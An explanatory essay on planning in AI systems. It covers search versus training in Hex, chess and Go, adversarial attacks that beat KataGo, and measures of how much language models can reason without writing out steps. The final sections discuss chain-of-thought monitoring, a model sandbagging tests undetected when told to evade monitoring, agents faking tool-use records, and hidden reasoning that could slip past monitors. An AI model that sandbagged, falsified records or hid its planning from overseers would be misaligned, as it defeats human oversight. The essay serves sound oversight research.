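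What the network imitated also mattered. One version learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. They predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training penalized it less for confusing two moves of similar value, and so concentrated on choices between moves that differed more in value.

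As the loop continued, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions of the full search. The final program won 59% of games against MoHex, a champion Hex program that ran ten times as many simulations. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used an independently developed version of the loop with about 100,000 times as much training computation. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

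Expert iteration, a form of amortised planning, spends most of its running time on the searches that produce the training data rather than on adjusting the network.

### The exchange rate in Hex

To measure how training and search trade off, Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages, and played about 700 million games between them. MoHex plays perfectly on boards of this size, so Jones could set perfect play as the zero point of the rating scale.

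On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much compute at decision time to play equally well. A program that had needed to search 64 positions per move would then need only about four. This substitution continues until the program searches only the current position and plays the network's choice.

Suppose a program searches 512 positions per move, the most Jones tried, and we want the same strength from one forward pass of the same network. Each tenfold increase in training divides the search needed by 15. Since 15^2.3 is about 512, training has to grow by a factor of 10^2.3, or about 200. This assumes that the relationship holds over the whole range and that all the extra compute goes into longer training. If some of it went into a larger network, each forward pass would use more compute, which would offset part of the reduction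 from searching less.

Replacing search with longer training suits a system that can run few sequential steps. Cutting the search from 512 positions to one can remove hundreds of consecutive forward passes, and the extra training adds no steps at decision time.

Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold, and the training needed to play better than randomly grew fourfold. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, the same card would need about six days for 11×11, ten months for 13×13 and nearly 100,000 years for 19×19.

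Still, the training grew far less than the game did. A 9×9 board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 board, and each cell can be empty, black or white, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. A table listing every position would have to grow by roughly that factor. The networks needed only seven times the training because most of what they had to learn applies to many positions.

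### Where the exchange rate gets worse

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended Jones's experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They found that the rate at which training replaces search depends on how strong the program already is. Among weak programs, a tenfold increase in training cut the search needed by a factor of about 40. Near perfect play, it took about 40 times as much training to cut search by a factor of 13, and at perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

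Larger networks alone got no closer than about 500 Elo points to perfect play, and the program had to search more positions to improve further. Trading training for search also stayed reasonably efficient over only about a 40-fold range in either kind of compute, and cutting the search from 512 positions to one is a 512-fold change. The estimate of 200 times the training is therefore probably too low for a strong program.

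This is consistent with results in chess, where even the best networks without search remain hundreds of Elo points behind programs that search. If chess is like Hex, the last few hundred points take the most training to gain without search.

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at other methods, and expected that for most tasks developers could cut the compute per use of a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. They found the widest range of tradeoffs for tasks such as programming and formal proofs, where a computer can check an answer with little compute. On these tasks, a model can make a huge number of attempts and keep one that works, so 100,000 to a million times more compute per problem might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. They had low confidence in the upper end of this range because it goes well beyond their data.

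A later comparison of language models gives a rate close to the one Jones found for Hex. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models that reached the same score on a set of hard science questions. The model trained with a tenth of the other's compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the other's 111,300. This is a single comparison, and the extra tokens are written reasoning, which need not involve comparing possible futures, so the agreement with Hex may be partly luck.

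### Paying once or paying every time

Training trades with search at close to an even rate, which may seem surprising because training has to cover every position that might come up. Training is attractive because developers do it once, whereas search has to be repeated for every decision.

Extra training reduces total compute only if the system makes enough decisions. Let T be the compute used for training and S the compute used for one decision. At Jones's rate, a developer can train with 10T instead of T and reduce each decision from S to S/15. The extra training uses 9T and each decision saves 14S/15, so the savings match the extra training compute after about 9.6 × T/S decisions.

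A board-game program may have to play a very large number of moves before extra training saves computation overall. Suppose a Hex program has used 10^16 operations in training, a tenth of Jones's largest budget for the 9×9 board. A network large enough for perfect play on that board needs about 500,000 operations per position, so a search of 64 positions takes 32 million. Training up to the largest budget would save computation overall only after about three billion moves, or 75 million games of 40 moves each, so search takes far less computation for someone who wants to play a few thousand games.

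Popular language models are in the opposite situation. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about as much compute as generating 10^12 tokens. If 300 million people each used such a model for 1,000 tokens a day, it would generate 10^12 tokens in just over three days. If training with ten times as much compute cut the compute per token to a tenth, the savings in compute would offset the extra training in about a month. Even if the same cut took 100 times as much training compute, the savings would offset it in about a year.

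Developers already make a similar trade when they train a smaller model for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one and costs less to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the usual formula recommends for getting the best model from a training budget. This trade reduces the computation for each token, but it doesn't remove a search.

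Users pay for search every time they run it, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* A developer who expects this may prefer to search now and train later.

### A language model that plays with and without search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of playing with the same model, MAV. It has the architecture of a Gemini language model and 2.7 billion parameters, but they trained it only on text about chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, MAV lists legal moves with a value for each, then names the best move.

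In the first mode, the program plays MAV's choice without building a tree. In the second, called external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and gets the values of moves from MAV. In every game except Hex, MAV also generates the new position after each move, so the search doesn't need a program that implements the rules. The ratings in the table are relative to a plain search with 100 random playouts, which is set to zero in each game, so ratings can't be compared across columns.

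| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | not tested | not tested |

In chess, the trained model adds far more than the search around it. It is 1,367 points better than the crude search, and 2,000 simulations add another 340. In Connect Four, the model alone is barely better than random playouts, and 100 simulations guided by it add 244 points. Part of that gain comes from a better way of reading MAV's values, which the searchless version didn't use in Connect Four or Hex. That method added only 50 points in chess, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Search may help more in Connect Four because it is a small game in which short forced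 sequences matter a great deal.

In the third mode, internal search, the model searches without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained a version of MAV to write out a small search as text. It lists its best few moves, writes the position after each, evaluates the replies and passes the values back up to choose a move. The largest search they tested covered four moves at each of two levels, or at most 20 new positions. In one example, the model's first choice was a queen move, but after searching one step further along three lines it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

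Playing strength rose steadily with the amount of text the model wrote, and its search trees had the right shape 99.6% of the time. So a language model can learn to carry out a real search if it can write the search down. The ratings from these games aren't directly comparable with the others, because the games stopped as soon as one side had an advantage of 12 pawns. They were stopped early because the model sometimes played aimlessly in won positions.

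### Rare positions

Training improves a network most in the positions it sees most often. Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position occurred in games played by AlphaZero-style programs in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. A position's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common position occurred about a thousandth as often as the most common one.

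They then compared the networks' evaluations in Connect Four with the exact results from a program that solves the game. The evaluations got worse as positions got rarer, even though the time the program needed to solve them fell exponentially with rarity. Rare positions tend to come later in the game than common ones, so they have far fewer continuations to search. The networks were therefore weakest where search takes the least time, which is a good reason to use both networks and search.

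In checkers and Oware, an African board game, networks above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. These games converge on a fairly small number of endings, so late positions are unusually common in training. The larger networks evaluated late positions better but early positions worse, and early positions matter more for the result.

### Chess with unfamiliar positions

To test a network on kinds of positions it had never seen, Mészáros and colleagues removed from its training data every position that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens. On these positions, the network made legal moves about 97% of the time, but it agreed with Stockfish's best move in only 30% of them, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice. The network's knowledge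 of how the pieces move generalized better than its knowledge of which moves are good.

They also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened levels of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it finished third, just behind the second-strongest level. In Chess960 it finished fifth and lost about 240 Elo points relative to the same opponents, even though a full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last.

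On Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start.

Schultz and colleagues found that their network, MAV, was as strong as DeepMind's earlier searchless transformer in ordinary chess. In Chess960, which only MAV had trained on, it was 70 points stronger. Both networks lost ground to Stockfish in Chess960, but the earlier one lost 73 points more against every level of Stockfish in the tournament. Training on Chess960 thus recovered part of the loss.

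Search with 2,000 simulations also helped MAV, which gained 324 points in Chess960 and 340 in ordinary chess. The Chess960 gain more than makes up for what MAV lost in that variant against any level of Stockfish. But because search helped about as much in ordinary chess, it did not specifically repair MAV's weakness in Chess960.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used probes to look in DeepMind's transformer for concepts that human players use, such as a knight on a square where no pawn can attack it. The most accurate probes lost 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy when tested on Chess960 instead of ordinary chess. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960. The results of Schultz and colleagues' tournament don't support such a large drop in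 playing strength. The probes are also weak evidence about playing strength, since a probe trained on ordinary positions may fail on new ones even when the network still uses the information correctly.

### The blind spot of superhuman Go programs

Chess960 changes the game, but researchers found large failures in Go by changing only the opponent. Go players place stones on a grid, usually 19×19, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's moves, but it had to play by the normal rules.

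The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got the network to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use, and the game ends when both players pass. Just before losing, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

A small amount of search fixed this fault. The adversary still won up to 88% of games when KataGo searched 8 positions per move, but only 8% with 16 positions and none with 32. The loss was only one move away, and the rules give the exact score at the end of a game, so even a small search could find the mistake.

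Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures it. It won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it searched 10 million. KataGo is already far stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

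Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

Search probably works so poorly here because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until one move before it lost the ring. If the network misjudges every position before the capture, examining more of them mostly produces more wrong values until a line reaches the capture. Stockfish had a similar problem with Leela's fortress.

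KataGo's training through self-play also qualifies an argument for expert iteration. Anthony and colleagues thought tree search would stop a network from adapting too closely to its current opponent, because the search considers several replies to each move. But if neither side tries to surround a ring during self-play, the program gets little practice at defending one, however carefully it searches each position. Kahneman and Klein ask for adequate practice and feedback before trusting a human expert's intuition, and KataGo lacked both for these positions.

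### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after more training and tried two others. The first was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the fault came from processing the board mainly in small neighbourhoods.

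| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo or the transformer searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special training positions, to May 2024 | New version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
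| Vision transformer | New version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The new adversaries beat every defence, mostly with variants of the ring that changed its size or the stones inside it. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and beat a version from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 positions per move. More search weakened that attack considerably, as it did the newly trained adversary's attack in the table.

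The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat every adversary it had met except the last, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents, might eventually protect KataGo against new attacks too.

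The vision transformer also failed, although its network had a different design and learned only from its own games. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without further training. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from the self-play training these programs share. Training on more examples has not yet given KataGo a general rule for defending rings, although a human player can explain one to a novice in a few words.

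## How much can language models plan without writing out their steps?

KataGo only loses a game when it misjudges a ring of stones, but language models now run programs and browse the internet for people, so their developers want to know what the models are planning. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which Fortune (2026) lists among the methods companies use to catch unintended or unauthorised actions by AI agents. But a reader can't see a plan that the model works out entirely in its activations.

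### Why long plans should appear in the text

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues gave a reason to expect long plans to appear in a model's written output. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the argument, a standard transformer can pass results from its later layers back to its early layers only by writing tokens, so it has to write out some of its reasoning when a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. Because models first learn to write by imitating people, the words should mean roughly what a human reader thinks they mean.

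Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025 that support the argument. The models in these studies could do well on a task only if they wrote out their reasoning, and they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read this reasoning. That may change, because a transformer can in theory conceal reasoning in innocent-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

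Skilled recognition is a possible exception to the argument. A chess master can play a familiar sacrifice at a glance, having learned from years of study to recognise when it works. A model that has practised a certain kind of plan in training may also need only a few steps to produce it, and those could fit into one forward pass. The argument is therefore strongest for plans that are long and new to the model.

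### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much sequential computation a system can do without showing its steps. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the prompt and every written token count as readable, so the longest hidden chain lies within a single forward pass.

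Each operation may combine two numbers or transform one, so adding four numbers has a depth of two.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That is two steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That is four steps.
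- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes three steps.

The total is nine, although the network carries out 24 multiplications.

They did the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models, using the longest input each model accepts.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
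| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length makes even less difference. The largest model's bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so lengthening the text from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens raises the bound only from 11,522 to 11,662.

These figures are upper bounds on the number of steps and don't measure skill. A Gemma model with random weights would have the same bound as the trained one but couldn't plan anything. Trained models may also use few of the steps available to them. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, yet it learned to trace only five links when researchers trained it on star graphs.

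### Designs with longer hidden chains

Some designs let a model continue its reasoning without writing anything readable. In Coconut, a 2024 proposal, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If people can't interpret these states, the hidden chain runs through every reasoning step. With a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B, 500 such steps could form a hidden chain of about 5.8 million operations. If the model wrote 500 ordinary tokens instead, the longest hidden chain would still be at most 11,662 operations.

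A model that stores unreadable notes for later use could do even more planning without readable steps. Each time it reads a note, processes it and writes a new one, the chain of computation gets longer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't give a limit on its length based on the size of the network or the length of the text.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before each token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. In some versions, the early loops for one token can also use the late loops' outputs from previous tokens. The hidden chain of computation can then keep growing throughout the text, even with only a few loops per token.

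All these calculations depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose counting a point in the computation as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Developers must also not have added new kinds of output since then, or changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data. This rule excludes Coconut's internal states, as well as designs that blend several possible words into one input.

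They call the resulting measure NLS depth. For a standard transformer it is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each token's list of numbers, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the lists raises this to only 5,160, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 9,840.

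An auditor can work out NLS depth before training starts, because it depends only on the model's design, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model. It therefore doesn't reflect what the model learns. NLS depth stays the same if the model's written reasoning turns into gibberish during training, or if developers train the model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps. A practised plan is an example of the second case, so a low NLS depth can't rule one out.

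These questions became practical in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was a looped transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models.

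OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary text. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth plausibly contributed to the change, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

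### Tasks that take people a few minutes

Since depth doesn't measure skill, researchers also test what models can do when they have to answer immediately. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions. These covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related skills. Prompts and restrictions on the output kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

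The team estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some questions and used estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for many others. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the human time increases. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon is about three minutes. Across all the models, it doubled every 373 days. Horizons for long programming tasks, where models can write out their reasoning, have doubled every 182 days. At these rates, horizons grow almost eightfold in three years without written reasoning and about 65-fold with it. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

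The estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, so the horizon would grow anywhere from threefold to more than ninetyfold over three years. The interval includes the 182-day doubling time for programming tasks, so we can't conclude from this comparison alone that ability without written reasoning grows more slowly. The interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

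Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days, with a much narrower interval of 341 to 571 days, but that interval leaves out the uncertainty in the token counts.

Memorised facts could explain part of the results, because models can answer some of the questions by recall instead of working them out. Ward and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't capture only reasoning, but they think it tracks reasoning fairly well because many of the questions require it. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, so the growth doesn't come from a single kind of question.

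Human time is also an imperfect guide to the number of steps a model needs. A person may spend three minutes on a sum that a model can do largely in parallel, or on remembering a formula that the model recalls at once. A three-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can do anything like three minutes of human planning.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra did so well on these questions that they could no longer measure its horizon properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 question sets in a September 2026 test. The fitted curve was so flat that it gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit.

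The team added ten imaginary question sets that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, to get a more sensible curve. This cut the estimate of its horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The team's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Ward and colleagues had expected horizons of only about seven minutes by 2028.

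It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail at tasks that take many hours, but the estimate depends on how many such tasks the team adds. It rises to 1.6 hours with one imaginary set of 32-hour tasks and falls to 13 minutes with twenty sets that start at one hour. Without written reasoning, Astra is clearly much better than GPT-5.5, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

The scores on individual question sets are easier to interpret.

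| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made its smallest gains on the grid puzzles and crosswords, where one entry often depends on several others. It improved much more on chess puzzles, for which the earlier sections suggest that learned patterns can do a great deal. Yet it also answered chains of up to ten look-ups perfectly, and a chain is a plain case of steps that build on one another. (A network can shorten such a chain by doubling pointers, so ten look-ups needn't take ten rounds.)

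### Putting two or three facts together

Questions that combine facts make the steps a model has to take easier to count. To answer "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?", a model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call each step a hop, and the second hop can't begin until the first has produced a number.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models can answer two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, without writing out their steps. They studied this partly for safety reasons, because if models can't do it, they may also have to write out the complicated reasoning needed to cause serious harm. The researchers taught models, including GPT-4o, fictional facts that the models couldn't have seen before. The models could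 combine two facts silently if they had learned them together or had them in the prompt, but failed completely when they had learned them separately.

Facts from a model's original training seem to be easier to combine. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on real facts such as ages at death, Nobel Prize winners and the order in which US states joined the union. He chose unrelated facts so that the full question was unlikely to appear in the training data, and made sure that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

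| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt couldn't fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Unreported reasoning may still have inflated Gemini's score, but the chance is small.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones correctly. Models were also better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same length, as we would expect of a parallel system, which can recall all the facts in a sum at once.

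Meaningless extra text also helped. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. In a standard transformer, these tokens add no sequential steps, because the layers process them in parallel with the rest of the prompt. They do add parallel computation and room for intermediate results, so a shortage of layers can't have been the only limit on the models' performance.

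Subramani wrote new questions to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series, the model had to find the inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element whose atomic number equals that count. The questions differed in how they identified the city.

| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
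| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

With 20 to 50 attempts per question, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when at least one of the facts is rather obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Because he had just made up many of the questions, Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It may still have skipped some steps, for instance if "Einstein" and "Ulm" are so closely linked that the model treats them as one item.

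Looping could explain the improvement. A network may store a fact in its early layers, and if that fact is first needed halfway through a pass, a standard transformer can't go back to those layers to retrieve it. A looped transformer runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the fact on the next loop. It can also carry much more information from one loop to the next than would fit into a written word. Subramani finds this more convincing than OpenAI's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent, but nobody outside the company can compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that has no loops.

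His results also show that a model's time horizon is a poor guide to its performance on a particular kind of task. The questions Astra gets wrong would each take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes to answer, well below Astra's estimated horizon.

### Rhymes and articles planned in advance

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model planned it, so researchers also look for plans in the activations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes one example, in which the first line is about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude's second line compares the person's hunger to a starving rabbit. The Anthropic team found activity that represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they altered this activity, both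 the last word of the line and the words leading up to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires two effects. In forward planning, the model represents a future word in a way that causes it to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the text in between so that the word fits. A probe that can predict a future word isn't enough to show planning, because it would also succeed on a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan.

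One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to complete prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to pick "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

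Smaller models sometimes had the right answer but didn't use it in time. When asked how many dogs were left, they could work out that the answer was one but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the models relied on a plan by switching off features that represented the coming word. The models then chose "an" less often where it was correct. Making these features five times as strong corrected many of the mistakes, while strengthening random features didn't help. Even the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had such features, although they often failed at the task.

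The models looked ahead a word or two here, but they did much less planning over a whole line of verse. The largest one completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't prepare for it, since the model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original second line as from the altered one. It seems to keep track of the sound it needs and choose a suitable word only near the end of the line.

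In a minority of couplets, the larger models did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan case by case rather than through one general mechanism. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning because the model always has the correct preceding text, as in the Clever Hans cheat. Reinforcement learning may encourage more planning because the model has to continue from its own earlier output.

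None of these experiments found a model comparing several possible continuations, so they are evidence of look-ahead and not of search.

### Planning while writing out the reasoning

A model might also represent where its written reasoning is going long before it gets there. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this with probes on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model they trained for the purpose. At each point in the reasoning, they used the probes to predict the next few words, the total length and the final answer. The 12 tasks ranged from general knowledge to puzzles with many steps.

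On the puzzles, the answer appeared in the activations only at the end. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The smaller model counted the occurrences one by one, and the probe's prediction stayed near chance until the last digit, when its confidence in the correct answer rose above 90%. Another task was to decide whether two points lie on the same loop of links, and the answer appeared only after the model had traced the complete route in writing.

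On easier questions, the probes could often roughly predict the answer from the first few words. Xu, Yu and colleagues think these early predictions reflect a general impression based on familiar patterns, since the predictions became stable only near the end. They used such signals to let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning on up to 16% of problems, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. A model that is free to write out its steps also doesn't need to work out the answer early. These results therefore show what models normally do, and may underestimate what they could do if they had to answer immediately.

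Models can fail at a problem even when they have enough layers to solve it. When the models had to answer the even-or-odd question without writing out their steps, they did hardly better than guessing. Yet Li and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to solve a very similar problem in one pass. Large language models have more than enough layers for this, so they must not have learned the parallel method.

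### More expertise or more reasoning?

Models can do more in a single pass than they used to. They may be storing more expertise, so that more problems are familiar and need little work, or they may be getting better at carrying out new chains of reasoning internally.

Some evidence favours expertise. When Greenblatt limited his two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although the questions still had two hops. The Qwen-3 models learned to plan for common cases, such as "a" and "an", before harder ones. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown only slowly in recent years. If the same is true of the models that Ward and colleagues tested, most of the improvement up to GPT-5.5 must have come from using a similar number of steps better.

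Stored facts can't explain everything, because Subramani's questions were new and the answers to chained look-ups depend on following the chain. Depth seems to matter as well. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, among open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with twice the time horizon. At that rate, a model with twice the layers would have about six times the horizon, which is close to the ratio between the 19-minute estimate for Astra and GPT-5.5's three minutes. But deeper models usually differ in other ways too, and running the same layers twice probably helps less than adding new ones.

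The two explanations also overlap, because a model can become an expert in a method. The six-layer network that learned to search graphs had never seen its test graphs, but it had merged sets of nodes hundreds of millions of times in training, so it was reasoning about new problems with a well-learned procedure. Astra may have acquired a similar procedure for chains of facts. If so, the improvement could extend to many problems with new content, but not to problems that need an unfamiliar method.

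If a model can plan silently only in situations it has practised, a new and complicated plan should still leave traces in its text for monitors to find. A general method for chaining steps would remove part of that protection. Developers could test which kind of expertise a model has by varying the number of steps and the familiarity of the problem separately.

Even a short silent plan can be dangerous. Ward and colleagues think the equivalent of three minutes of human reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether it is being tested. They doubt it is enough to form a long-term plan to gain power. But a model may not need to work out such a plan all at once. In a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, the agents faked some records of their software tool use. A model that can silently think of a way to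 fake such records might then be able to write out the rest of its reasoning where no monitor will look.
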